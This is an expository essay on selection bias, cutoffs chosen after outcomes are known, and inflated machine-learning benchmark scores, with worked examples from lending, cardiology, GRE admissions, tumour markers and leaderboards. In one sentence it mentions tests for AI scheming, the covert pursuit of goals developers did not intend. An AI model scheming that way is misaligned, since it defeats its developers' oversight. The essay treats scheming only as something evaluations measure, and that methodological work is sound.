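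Suppose there are 1,000 applications, and that making a bad loan and refusing a good borrower are equally serious mistakes. The algorithm would refuse 100 loans that the officers approved. Of these, 75 ended in default and 25 were repaid, so the algorithm would make 50 fewer mistakes on them. It would also approve 100 applications that the officers refused. If all of those borrowers repaid, it would make 150 fewer mistakes overall, but if they all defaulted, it would make 50 more, so the company couldn't tell which system was better. If the algorithm approved only 20 of the refused applications, it would make between 30 and 70 fewer mistakes overall, and would be better in every case. So it is easier to show that a new rule is better if it seldom accepts people whom the old one rejected.

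A randomised trial of two groups of loan officers, one more lenient than the other, would narrow the range further. The lenient group would make some loans that the other group would have refused, and the company would see whether those borrowers repaid.

### How selection can reverse a prediction

An algorithm trained on selected cases can do worse than guessing on cases that were not selected. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, which patients would need a stent or bypass operation. They trained the models only on patients whose doctors had ordered cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart.

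The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a model scores a random patient who had the outcome higher than a random patient who didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Among catheterised patients, the models' accuracy was between 0.74 and 0.77. They then applied the models to about 66,000 emergency visits by patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. There, accuracy at predicting serious heart events within 30 days was only 0.38 to 0.48, so patients with higher scores tended to have fewer of these events.

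This happens because doctors usually order the examination for a patient with a normal ECG only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Suppose 10% of patients have a heart condition that does not affect the ECG.

| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Examined, with the condition | 60 | 90 |
| Examined, without the condition | 45 | 720 |
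| Share with the condition, among those examined | 57% | 11% |
| Share with the condition, among the others | 4% | 5% |

A model trained on the examined patients would predict higher risk for those with a normal ECG. This is collider bias, which arises when two things (here the ECG and the other symptoms) both affect who enters the data, creating a relation between them that does not exist in the whole population.

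The models may have scored poorly among unexamined patients partly because the outcome changed from needing a procedure to having a serious heart event. But Schubert and colleagues also compared models trained on different diagnoses, using the same unexamined patients and outcome. A model trained to recognise suddenly blocked arteries, which often show on an ECG, scored 0.71, while one trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.31. In the tenth of patients that the angina model scored lowest, 34% had a serious heart event, compared with 6% in the tenth it scored highest.

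In simulations, giving more weight to examined patients whose ECGs resembled those of unexamined patients did not prevent the reversal. Weighting by each patient's true chance of being examined prevented it, but that chance depended on information the model was not given. Begg and Greenes's correction has the same weakness.

### The dispute over GRE scores and physics doctorates

Admissions committees also weigh several criteria at once, so their decisions can produce the same bias. Many American graduate schools have used the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), which include general tests of verbal and quantitative reasoning and a separate physics test. In *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups*, Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2019) examined about one in eight of the physics doctoral students of 2000 to 2010. They estimated how completion depended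 on GRE scores, undergraduate grades, demographic details and programme rank, with separate analyses for all students, US students, US men and US women. The quantitative score was statistically significant in two of the four analyses, and the physics and verbal scores were significant in none. Miller and colleagues concluded that the usual admissions criteria fail to predict who will finish.

Weissman (2019), in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, objected that this analysis hid a real effect. A student with low scores who gets into a leading programme probably has unusually good references or research experience. Among students in programmes of similar rank, low scorers therefore tend to be stronger in ways the data do not include, which makes their results look better.

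To see how large the effect can be, let x be an applicant's test score and y their other strengths, both in standard deviations. Suppose x and y are unrelated among applicants, both follow bell curves, and a programme admits everyone whose x + y is above average.

- Selection leaves the variance of x − y at 2, but reduces the variance of x + y from 2 to 2(1 − 2/π), because only the upper half of the bell curve remains.
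- The covariance of x and y is a quarter of the difference between the variances of x + y and x − y, which is −1/π.
- The variance of x is a quarter of their sum, which is 1 − 1/π. The variance of y is the same.
- The correlation between x and y among admitted students is therefore −1/(π − 1), or −0.47.

Among admitted students, each extra point of test score comes with about half a point less of the other strengths. If both matter equally to success, the test will look only about half as useful as it is. If the other strengths matter more than about twice as much as the test score, admitted students with high scores will do worse on average than those with low scores. The standard correction for range restriction can't fix this, because it assumes equal slopes, which is false here. Grouping students by programme rank makes the bias worse, since students in similar programmes are more alike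 in overall strength as applicants.

Weissman also objected to including the quantitative and physics scores as separate predictors. The two are correlated, so each can look unimportant when the analysis includes the other, just as left shoe size adds little to right shoe size in predicting height. Weissman combined the scores and calculated an effect about 4.5 times its standard error, far more than chance would explain. Among US students, the odds of finishing were about twice as high at the 90th percentile of the combined score as at the 10th.

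In *Response to comment on “Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access”*, Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2020) defended grouping by rank because programmes differ in how they fund and mentor students. They also ran an analysis without the rank groups, in which the physics score had almost the same weak effect as before (p = 0.06). But they measured each student's score against the average for that student's own programme. As Weissman answered, this groups students even more finely, so it can't rule out the bias. The analysis also left out the quantitative score, the stronger of the two predictors.

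The reply contains some evidence for Weissman's view. Miller and colleagues compared how well several models fitted the data, treating gaps of more than 2 points as meaningful. A model with only undergraduate grades was 7.6 points behind the best model for all students and 3.8 behind for US students, though it was the best for US women. So GRE scores seem to help somewhat in predicting who finishes. The middle half of the sample also spanned only 10 percentile points on the quantitative test, compared with 22 for all physicists who took it, which would weaken any relation between scores and finishing. But Miller and colleagues are right that ignoring differences between programmes could exaggerate the effect of scores. We can't tell from data on admitted students how large the effect would be among all applicants.

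Both supporters and critics of a test can misread results that cover only the people who passed. Weissman quotes Miller's argument, made elsewhere, that admissions predict no better than a coin flip because only half of American doctoral students in science and engineering finish. This argument judges admissions only by the success rate of those admitted. By the same reasoning, selection for the US Olympic track trials would be worse than chance, since fewer than 10% of the athletes selected make the team.

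*The Physics GRE does not help applicants "stand out"* (2020) also argues against the test because a common cut, at the 50th percentile of the physics GRE, would have excluded nearly 30% of the students who later won prestigious research fellowships. That is a serious loss, but about half of test takers score below the 50th percentile, so those above it were more than twice as likely to win a fellowship. Some of that advantage may come from admissions, because at least a third of programmes use a cut and the applicants they reject have less chance of winning one.

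### Ways to learn about the rejected

Each way of finding out how rejected people would have done covers a different group of them.

| Method | Whose success it can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting some non-qualifiers at random | Everyone who had a chance of selection | More failures, and staff may treat these people differently |
| Using an accidental admission | The people the accident let in | Later decisions may still depend on the score |
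| Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers | The people on whom they disagree | They may differ in accuracy as well as strictness |
| Comparing people just above and below the cut | People close to the cut | No information about anyone far below it |

Random admission requires the fewest assumptions, and it can be done on a smaller scale than in the Air Forces experiment. Suppose the Air Forces had trained the 199 qualifiers plus 100 of the other 944 men, chosen by lottery, and 16 of the 100 had graduated. The 95% confidence interval for the test's sensitivity would then be about 33% to 54%. With no follow-up of the men who failed the test, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 11% to 100%. The organisers could also give applicants near the cut a higher chance of selection, since they are less likely to fail the training. If the organisers record each person's chance of selection, they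 can give more weight to those who had a small chance, and the assumption behind Begg and Greenes's correction will be true by design.

Weissman proposed a trial that would randomly assign physics departments to use or ignore GRE scores for a year and then have them switch. Miller and colleagues thought that relying on volunteer departments would bias the results and that the money would be better spent on mentoring. Volunteers might differ from other departments, which would limit how widely the results apply, but the comparison among the volunteers would still be fair.

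Comparing people just above and just below the cut is easier when outcomes happen to exist for both groups, as they did in the Navy. *Performance of Navy Service Members Erroneously Enlisted* gives results for 524 eligible men with raw scores from 31 to 33 and 247 ineligible men with scores from 24 to 29. Of the eligible men, 74% were still serving and 20% had completed skill school, compared with 70% and 12% of the ineligible men. Chance could easily explain the gap in retention but probably not the gap in school completion. That gap may partly reflect how the Navy assigned men to school, though, and some of the ineligible men may have lacked diplomas.

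Such comparisons are easy to misread when the cut decides who gets in. If researchers know the later earnings of both accepted and rejected applicants, a sudden jump in earnings at the cut suggests that admission itself raised them. The jump doesn't show that the test predicts earnings, because applicants one point apart have almost the same ability.

Boyer concluded that the Navy should not lower its standards as long as it could find enough recruits. But the men just above the cut had results much closer to those of the men just below it than to those of eligible recruits as a whole, 49% of whom had completed skill school. If the Navy was right to turn away the men just below the cut, it had almost as much reason to turn away those just above it.

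## Cuts chosen after the outcomes are known

When people just above a cut do about as well as people just below it, the cut could reasonably have gone somewhere else. An analyst who already has the outcomes can put it wherever the people above and below it differ most. Medical researchers have done this for decades, especially with tumour markers, which are measurements such as the amount of a protein in a tumour. Statisticians have worked out how much this practice exaggerates the results.

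### Trying every cut and keeping the best

Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, set out the usual procedure in cancer research, known as the minimum p-value method:

1. Take each value of the marker in turn as a cut, and divide the patients into those above it and those below it.
2. Test whether the two groups differ in survival, and note the p-value.
3. Keep the cut with the lowest p-value, call it "optimal", and publish the survival curves and p-value for that cut.
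4. In most cases, enter the resulting high-or-low variable into a larger analysis alongside other risk factors.

A p-value is the chance of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if the marker had nothing to do with survival. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below .05, which limits the chance of a false positive to one in 20 when they run a single test. With the minimum p-value method, they run dozens of tests and report only the one with the lowest p-value, so that limit no longer holds.

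Suppose 100 patients have a blood test that is irrelevant to their disease, and 50 of them are alive five years later. An analyst then tries five cuts on the test results.

| Patients above the cut | Survival above the cut | Survival below the cut | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65% | 46% | .13 |
| 30 | 63% | 44% | .08 |
| 40 | 65% | 40% | .014 |
| 50 | 56% | 44% | .23 |
| 60 | 55% | 43% | .22 |

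The p-values come from the chi-square statistic, N(ad − bc)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)], where a, b, c and d are the sizes of the four groups and N is their total. With 40 patients above the cut, a is 26, b is 14, c is 24 and d is 36, so the statistic is 6.0 and the p-value is .014. New patients above the same cut would survive at a rate of 50%, like everyone else, but an analyst who published only the row for this cut would seem to have found a useful test.

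Trying 80 cuts is less likely to produce a false positive than running 80 unrelated tests, because moving the cut past one patient hardly changes the groups. If a share s of patients falls below one cut and a larger share t below another, the correlation between the two test statistics for a marker unrelated to the outcome is √(s(1 − t) / (t(1 − s))). For cuts at 50% and 51% of the patients, the correlation is .98, so the second test adds almost no new information. For cuts at 10% and 90%, it is only .11. Altman puts the overall chance of a false positive at around 40%, about the same as for ten unrelated tests at the 5% level (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40).

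Many studies did not use this mathematics even though it was already available. *Defining an Optimal Cut-Point Value in ROC Analysis* credits the method to Miller and Siegmund, who in 1982 worked out how large the best chi-square statistic tends to be when the marker is irrelevant. In a 1990 breast cancer study of the S-phase fraction, the share of tumour cells copying their DNA, Sigurdsson and colleagues recommended searching for cuts. They tried every cut, plotted the test statistic against it, and chose cuts at the two peaks, 7% and 12%.

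Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, objected that the highest peak shows which cut best fits the patients already studied, while the purpose of a study is to learn about other patients. The search had also probably detected a property of the tumours other than the S-phase fraction, because the cut at 7% seemed to best separate tumours with a normal amount of DNA from the rest.

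### Correcting the best p-value

Altman, Lausen, Sauerbrei and Schumacher published a simple correction in 1994. Chalkidou, O’Doherty and Marsden (2015), in *False Discovery Rates in PET and CT Studies with Texture Features*, give it as

P_cor = −1.63 × P_min × (1 + 2.35 × ln P_min)

where P_min is the best p-value and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula works for best p-values between .0001 and .1, and it assumes that the analyst did not try cuts in the lowest or highest 10% of the values. If the best p-value is .05, its logarithm is −3.00 and the bracket comes to −6.04. Multiplying by −1.63 × .05 gives .49. An irrelevant marker would therefore produce a best p-value of .05 or lower about half the time.

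This is a shortcut for a longer formula, which Mizuno, Kitada and colleagues (2009), in *PrognoScan*, built into an online tool for cancer researchers:

P_cor = φ(z)(z − 1/z) ln[(1 − ε)² / ε²] + 4φ(z)/z

Here z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the best p-value (1.96 for .05), φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that point, and ε is the share of patients at each end where the analyst tries no cuts. With ε at 10%, the two terms are 0.37 and 0.12, which again add up to .49. With ε at 5%, the total is .62, because searching a wider range makes a chance finding more likely. Both results are higher than Altman's 40%, probably because the formula assumes a very large sample, with no limit on the number of possible cuts.

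In the invented example, the correction raises the p-value from .014 to .21. A p-value found by searching over cuts has to be about .002 to be as convincing as an ordinary p-value of .05.

Altman looked through a few recent issues of one cancer journal and quickly found three studies that had used the method or probably had. One, on breast cancer, reported p-values of .0224 and .0028 for two markers of how fast tumour cells divide. The correction raises them to .29 and .06. The researchers had also compared the markers with established risk factors and concluded that the second marker was the strongest predictor. Altman argues that the bias carries over into this larger analysis, so a marker whose cut was chosen by searching the data will often look more important than the other factors. A blood marker in a melanoma study remained significant after correction, with its p-value rising from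 below .001 to below .025.

The correction is also easy to misuse. *Predicting the occurrence of major adverse cardiac events within 30 days*, a study of patients who had blood vessel surgery, calculated corrected p-values by several formulas and judged significance by the smaller of two. Choosing the smaller value repeats, on a small scale, the kind of selection the correction is meant to account for.

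### Overstated accuracy and unstable cuts

Searching for a cut also makes a test look more accurate than it is. Researchers who study screening tests usually look for the cut with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Many then report the sensitivity and specificity at that cut for the same patients they used to choose it. Leeflang and colleagues simulated such studies in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection* (2008). When the true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, the estimates were about 90% in studies of 40 people and about 86% in studies of 200. Ewald described the same kind of bias in 2006.

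The best cut also varies widely between samples. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, describe an earlier study of 13,255 people who completed the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 30. In the full data, the best cut was 11. The researchers then drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes and searched for the best cut in each.

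| People in each sample | Range of "best" cuts | Samples in which the best cut was 11 | Average overstatement of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 to 17 | 30% | 6.5 points |
| 200 | 6 to 16 | 35% | 4.2 points |
| 500 | 6 to 14 | 53% | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 8 to 13 | 71% | 1.4 points |

A research team with 100 participants could thus have recommended a cut of 5 or of 17 for the same population. As samples grow, the accuracy estimate improves faster than the choice of cut. With 1,000 people, the estimate of sensitivity was only slightly too high, but almost three in ten samples still gave the wrong cut. Neighbouring cuts are often nearly as good as one another, so a little noise can change which one looks best.

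Levis and colleagues repeated the exercise with the PHQ-9, another depression questionnaire, using data on 44,503 people from 100 studies. In samples of 100, searching for the best cut overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 points, while specificity stayed within a point of its true value. The error was larger for sensitivity because only about 10% of these people had major depression. In a sample of 100, lowering the cut to catch one more of the roughly 10 people with depression raises sensitivity by about 10 points, while one more false alarm among the other 90 lowers specificity by only about 1 point. The best cut in a sample therefore depends heavily on the scores of a few people.

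Published studies of depression questionnaires are often small. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 of them, in which the median study had 194 participants, about 20 of whom had depression. In 76% of the studies, the best cut differed from a standard one. In 40% of those, or about 50 studies, the researchers recommended using their own cut in their population, often on the evidence of a couple of dozen cases.

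Some of the new cuts may have been right, because the best cut can depend on how researchers define the outcome. The best PHQ-9 cut was 10 when researchers diagnosed depression with semistructured interviews, but 8 when they used fully structured interviews designed for interviewers without clinical training. But chance can easily produce a two-point gap in samples of 100 or 200, so researchers can't tell from a single small study whether the difference is real.

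Unstable cuts also make it hard to combine studies. Altman mentions a review of 11 studies of cathepsin D, a protein in breast tumours, in which the cuts ranged from 24 to 78 units and the results varied widely. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* (Altman, McShane and colleagues, 2012) cites a review of the protein p53 in bladder cancer, in which some studies called a tumour positive if 1% of it stained for p53, while others required 75%. A researcher could therefore defend almost any cut by citing an earlier paper.

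### One gene in three groups of patients

Donnini, Bellan and colleagues (2026), in *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, deliberately used the method to see what it would produce. Earlier laboratory work had suggested that the gene TMEM164 helps glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, resist radiotherapy. To support this, the researchers behind that work had compared the survival of patients with high and low activity of the gene, but they used a single database and did not specify the cut.

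Donnini and colleagues searched for the best cut in three separate groups of patients. The table gives the hazard ratio, which is the death rate above the cut divided by the rate below it.

| | Larger Chinese group | Smaller Chinese group | North American group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 104 | 73 | 153 |
| Position of the best cut | Near the median | 67th percentile | 25th percentile |
| Hazard ratio, above the cut versus below | 1.83 | 1.79 | 0.71 |
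| p-value at the best cut | .0041 | .0295 | .0825 |
| Corrected p-value | .094 | .498 | .700 |
| Hazard ratio per standard deviation, with no cut | 1.19 | 1.26 | 0.95 |

A researcher with only the larger Chinese group could have published a hazard ratio of 1.83 and a p-value of .0041, and one with only the North American group might have concluded that high activity of the gene protects patients. None of the three results was significant after correction. Donnini and colleagues made the correction with software based on a related rank statistic. The short formula would have given somewhat different corrected values, .08, .35 and .65, but the same conclusion.

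The search also exaggerated the size of the effect. In the larger Chinese group, the death rate rose by a factor of 1.19 for each standard deviation of gene activity. If activity follows a bell curve, the average patient in the upper half is about 1.6 standard deviations above the average patient in the lower half. The expected ratio of their death rates is therefore 1.19 to the power 1.6, or about 1.3. The cut found by the search also divided the group almost in half, but it gave a ratio of 1.83.

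The gene's activity could still have a moderate effect on survival despite these results. Without a cut, the combined hazard ratio was 1.11 per standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.61). When Donnini and colleagues added patients with less advanced tumours to the larger Chinese group, they found a hazard ratio of 1.23 (p = .014). They did not treat this as a discovery, because they had not planned the analysis and the North American estimate was in the opposite direction.

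Chalkidou and colleagues reviewed 15 studies that tried to predict cancer outcomes from the texture of tumours on scans. The average study had 44 patients and tested 38 hypotheses, and eight also searched for cuts. Some studies had neither corrected their p-values nor validated their findings. When the reviewers corrected the p-values in those that reported enough detail, no result remained significant. The reviewers then took the survival times of 21 patients from one study, replaced the texture measurements with 100 sets of random numbers, which could have no real link to survival, and searched for the best cut in each set.

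Ten of the 100 random markers appeared to predict survival. For one of them, patients below the best cut lived an average of 20.7 months and those above it 14.6 months (p = .020). Using the marker's average value as the cut instead gave p = .178. The 10% rate is well below Altman's 40%, perhaps because 21 patients allow few different cuts, but it is still twice the nominal 5%. A team that tested 38 irrelevant markers this way could expect about four to appear predictive.

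Journals publish very few negative results to weigh against such discoveries. Altman, McShane and colleagues cite a review of 1,915 articles on cancer markers, of which fewer than 1.5% reported no significant result. Searching for cuts is one reason, but researchers can also choose among outcomes and subgroups, and unsuccessful studies often go unpublished.

Researchers still choose cuts after the outcomes are known. A July 2026 commentary on *Prognostic nutritional index and inflammatory indices as predictors of perioperative infection* criticises the study for using the same patients to choose its cuts and estimate their effects. The cuts included 51.4 on a nutrition index and 1,141 on an inflammation index, which are far more precise than such a search can justify. The commentary sensibly treats the direction of the effects as informative and the exact cuts as preliminary. Arredondo Montero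 (2025), in *A tailored fit that doesn’t fit all*, reports that reviewers often rate such studies as having a low risk of bias because they assume that a reported cut was chosen in advance.

### Cuts set by percentile or by cost

A cut at the median, or at any other percentile chosen in advance, does not create this bias. The analyst finds the cut from the scores alone, so chance patterns in the outcomes can't influence where it goes. In a 1991 letter, Altman also approved of dividing patients into three equal groups, which can reveal, for example, that patients with middling values do best. But the bias returns if the analyst tries the median, the thirds and the quarters and reports whichever works. It also arises when AI researchers try a grid of thresholds in this way on a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend.

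Percentile cuts also have a different weakness, because the value they correspond to depends on the group studied. The median among patients at a specialist hospital may be very high for the general population, so two studies that both divide patients at the median may be comparing quite different people. There is also no inherent reason to start treatment at the median.

A decision-maker can instead set the cut according to how bad each kind of mistake is. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) described how doctors could use decision theory to choose cuts based on harm to health or financial cost. In the simplest version, treating a healthy person does harm H and treating a sick person does good B. Treatment is worthwhile when the chance of disease, p, satisfies pB > (1 − p)H, or p > H / (H + B). If missing a case of depression is nine times as bad as giving someone an unnecessary interview,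 a clinic should interview everyone whose chance of depression is above 10%, so the cut goes at the score where the chance reaches 10%.

The right cut therefore depends on the disease. *Choosing the most appropriate cut-point for continuous variables* recommends high sensitivity for dangerous or fast-growing diseases and high specificity when treatment is risky.

The Youden index also involves a judgement about how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, though researchers who use it rarely say so. The index gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, so a missed case counts as (1 − P)/P times as bad as a false alarm, where P is the base rate. A missed case is therefore nine times as bad when 10% of people have the disease, and equally bad when half of them do. Choosing the cut that maximizes the index amounts to selecting everyone whose chance of disease is above the base rate.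 A clinic with few interviewers might reasonably want a higher cut than the one a statistical program reports as optimal.

Setting a cut from costs does require outcome data, because the analyst must estimate the chance of disease at each score. This is much safer than searching for the best cut, as long as the ratio of costs is fixed beforehand and the estimate uses the whole range of scores. But if the analyst tries every cut and presents the lowest total cost as a forecast, the forecast will be too low, for the same reason that a p-value chosen by searching over cuts is too low.

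### What the remedies can repair

Correcting the p-value is the easiest remedy, and a strong marker can remain significant after the correction. Mizuno and colleagues ran their tool on a well-known marker of cell growth and got 52 significant results in 152 corrected tests, when chance would produce about eight. In all but one of the 52, a high level of the marker went with worse survival. The tests were not independent, since some used the same patients, but so many results in the same direction are hard to attribute to chance.

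Their results for another gene, SIX1, are less secure. Five of 28 breast cancer tests were significant after correction, but four of the five included patients from Uppsala, Sweden, so they don't count as five independent confirmations. The formula also corrects only for the search within each test, not for the number of tests, and people are encouraged to run many when a tool makes searching easy. Still, the lowest of the five p-values, .0002, remains significant when multiplied by 28, so SIX1 may well matter.

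The 1994 formula also leaves the estimated effect as large as before. Altman, McShane and colleagues refer to methods that correct this overstatement, and *A new approach to dealing with the analysis of cutpoints* (Gregory and Burchill, 2013) proposes using simulations to adjust the survival curves as well as the p-value. Chalkidou and colleagues' claim that nobody can correct the overstatement therefore seems too strong. Such methods can shrink an exaggerated difference, but they can't show whether the cut is in the right place.

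Testing the cut on new patients gives the strongest evidence, provided the researchers change nothing. Chalkidou and colleagues describe a lung cancer study that was supposed to validate an earlier one but carried out another search instead. The earlier study had found that a texture measure called uniformity predicted survival, with a cut of 0.624. The later study selected a different measure, entropy, with a cut of 1.233, and part of its data came from the original patients.

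A fresh sample also has to be large enough. If it includes 20 people with the disease and the test detects 16, the estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The estimate avoids the bias that comes from searching for the best cut, but it is too imprecise to be much use. A fresh sample also only measures how well a cut works, so it cannot improve one that was set in the wrong place using an earlier, smaller sample.

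Researchers who have no new patients to test a cut on can use cross-validation. With 100 patients, they set aside 10, search for the best cut among the other 90, and use it to classify the 10. They repeat this with a different 10 each time until they have classified everyone, and then compare the high and low groups. They must repeat the search each time so that no patient's outcome helps choose the cut that classifies that patient. A single cut chosen from all 100 patients would already reflect the outcomes of those set aside.

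Two of the texture studies that Chalkidou and colleagues reviewed used cross-validation, and neither found that texture predicted outcomes. But each round of cross-validation may choose a different cut, so the result measures how well the search works, not how good any one cut is. Altman, McShane and colleagues point out that a problem with all the data, such as an unusual group of patients or a faulty measurement, will affect both the patients used for the search and those set aside.

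The simplest way to avoid the problem is to analyse the score without any cut, which also uses more of the information. If a marker follows a bell curve and risk changes steadily with it, dividing patients at the median loses about as much information as discarding 36% of them, and separating the top 10% from the rest loses about as much as discarding two thirds. A cut also implies that risk jumps at one value and is constant on each side of it, which Altman considered biologically unrealistic.

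Analysing the score without a cut also involves an assumption, usually that risk rises or falls in a straight line as the score increases. If patients with middling scores do best, a straight line may miss the effect completely. Researchers can check the assumption by fitting a flexible curve. Donnini and colleagues did this for TMEM164 and found no departure from a straight line in any of their three groups, so there was no sign of a natural threshold.

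A cut helps a doctor decide whether to treat a patient, or a school decide whether to admit an applicant. Gregory and Burchill accept that analysing the score without a cut is statistically sounder, but they point out that clinicians often need a cut to choose treatments according to a marker. Cuts are also easy to apply consistently, and a standard cut lets researchers compare their results. These are good reasons to use a cut, but not to choose the one with the lowest p-value. That is the cut whose division looks least like chance, which may not be the point where treatment starts to do more good than harm.

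Altman, McShane and colleagues suggest analysing the full range of scores before dividing patients into risk groups. Researchers can then choose a cut by weighing the harm of wrongly labelling a patient high-risk against the harm of wrongly labelling one low-risk, and test that cut on new patients. If they publicly register the cut before the new results come in, readers can check that it did not change. People who test AI models could do the same.

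Registration is not always possible, and an unplanned search can still suggest a cut worth testing. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, written for research on root canal treatment, requires authors to distinguish cuts they specified in advance from those they explored afterwards. Arredondo Montero also wants authors to report accuracy at every cut, not just the best one. A clinic that worries more about missed cases than the researchers did could then choose a lower cut from the same results.

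## Repeated attempts at machine learning benchmarks

Even a cut fixed in advance gives a misleading record if a developer can keep trying new versions of a model until one reaches it. This is similar to what tumour-marker researchers did when they tried different cuts on the same patients, except that the developer varies the model and keeps the cut fixed. It has been a problem in machine learning for years, because developers compete on leaderboards (public rankings of models by benchmark score) and can often test many versions before they publish one result.

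### How much of a high score is luck

Statisticians often treat a score as the sum of two parts, as *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes* does for patients' quality of life. One part is the true score, which is the average a candidate would get over many equivalent tests. The other is an error that changes from one test to the next. If a candidate scores x, the score to expect on a retest is

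M + ρ(x − M)

where M is the group's average and ρ is the correlation between scores on the two tests. This correlation equals the variance of true scores divided by the variance of observed scores, so it is low when errors are large or the candidates are nearly equal in ability.

Suppose a group of models averages 70% on a 200-question test, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 4 points. The error has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 points, so ρ is 16 / (16 + 10.5), or 0.60. A model that scored 78% should get about 74.8% on a retest, and one that scored 62% should rise to about 65.2%. The models haven't changed, but the first was probably lucky on the original test and the second unlucky.

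If the two measurements have different spreads, the slope is the correlation times the second measurement's standard deviation divided by the first's. In an example from *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding*, parents' heights have a standard deviation of 2 inches, their children's 2.8 inches, and the correlation is 0.5, which gives a slope of 0.7. A parent 2 inches (one standard deviation) above average can expect a child 1.4 inches (half a standard deviation) above average.

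If all the models are equally good, ρ is zero and the highest scorer should fall all the way back to the average. Reporting only the best of many scores therefore overstates how good the winner is, an effect called the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

### Twenty versions of one model

Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, each with a true score of 70%, and gives them a 200-question test with a pass mark of 75%. Each version answers 140 questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 6.5, so it has about a 7% chance of reaching the 150 needed to pass. If the versions' errors are independent, there is about a 76% chance that at least one passes. The best version should score about 76%, because the highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations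 above the mean.

| Versions tested | Chance that at least one passes | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 70% |
| 5 | 30% | 74% |
| 10 | 51% | 75% |
| 20 | 76% | 76% |
| 50 | 97% | 77% |

If the developer releases only the best version, its pass is genuine, but it would have the same 7% chance of passing a new set of questions as the discarded versions. With 800 questions, the chance that at least one of the 20 versions passes falls sharply, to about 2%, and the best version should score about 73%.

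The first few extra attempts inflate the score most. In this example, the best of 3 versions should score about 2.7 points too high, and the best of 50 about 7.3 points. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied developers who try many instructions for one model and report the best result. They found that this can overstate performance on new questions and change the conclusion about whether the chosen instructions beat the default ones. They propose fixing a shortlist of instructions, then using separate parts of a fresh set of questions to choose among them and to score the choice, much as in cross-validation.

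The 76% figure depends heavily on the attempts being independent, but versions of one model share most of their training and tend to fail the same questions. If all 20 versions gave identical answers, they would amount to a single attempt, with a 7% chance of passing. If every pair of scores had a correlation of .5, the chance that at least one version passes would be about 42%, and the best score would average about 74%.

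Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that the best of 27 related versions needs as large a lead to be convincing as the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how closely the versions are related. Agreement on individual questions can be a poor guide to how large a lead is needed. In one family of models, all further trained from the same original, the correlation was .90 across all questions but only .46 between overall scores. The overall score gave equal weight to a large general-knowledge test and a mathematics test less than a tenth of its size, so most of the luck came from the mathematics test, where the versions agreed less. The correlation between overall scores rose to .92 when Yang and Chen allowed for chance in which subjects the knowledge test covered, so even this estimate depends on which kinds of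 luck an analyst includes.

Some luck comes from the random choices a language model makes while writing an answer, even when the questions stay the same. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes a competition with 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. One unchanged system scored between 34 and 42 over 21 runs, with an average of 39.3. Nitarach put the chance of scoring 42 or more at 5.6% per run. At that rate, someone who submitted the system 42 times, the number of entries Nitarach used, would have about a 91% chance of reaching 42 at least once. A variant with different instructions scored 41 and looked like an improvement, but it scored 38 and 34 when rerun, and its average was below the unchanged system's.

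### The Ladder

Entrants who see each score before making the next attempt can inflate their results much faster than by picking the best of a fixed set. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on contests like those of the company Kaggle, in which entrants predict hidden labels and the public leaderboard uses only some of the labels. With yes-or-no labels, it works as follows:

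1. Submit many lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
3. For each label, submit the answer that most of these lists give.

Each list the attacker keeps agrees with the leaderboard's labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 labels and 500 random lists, the final entry should score about 58% on the leaderboard, but it would still be right only half the time on other labels.

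In Blum and Hardt's remedy, called the Ladder, the organiser compares each new entry with the entrant's previous best. If the new entry is better by more than a set margin, the organiser publishes its score. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old score, so the entrant learns very little from a failed attempt. In the version they recommend for real contests, the margin is the standard error of the difference between the two entries.

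On an ordinary leaderboard, the error an attacker can create grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 can multiply the error by ten. With the same increase, the guaranteed limit on the Ladder's error grows by at most about a quarter. Some winner's curse remains even with the Ladder. Blum and Hardt prove that, with k entries and n questions, no scoring method can guarantee an error smaller than roughly √(log k / n), even if nobody adapts their entries to earlier scores.

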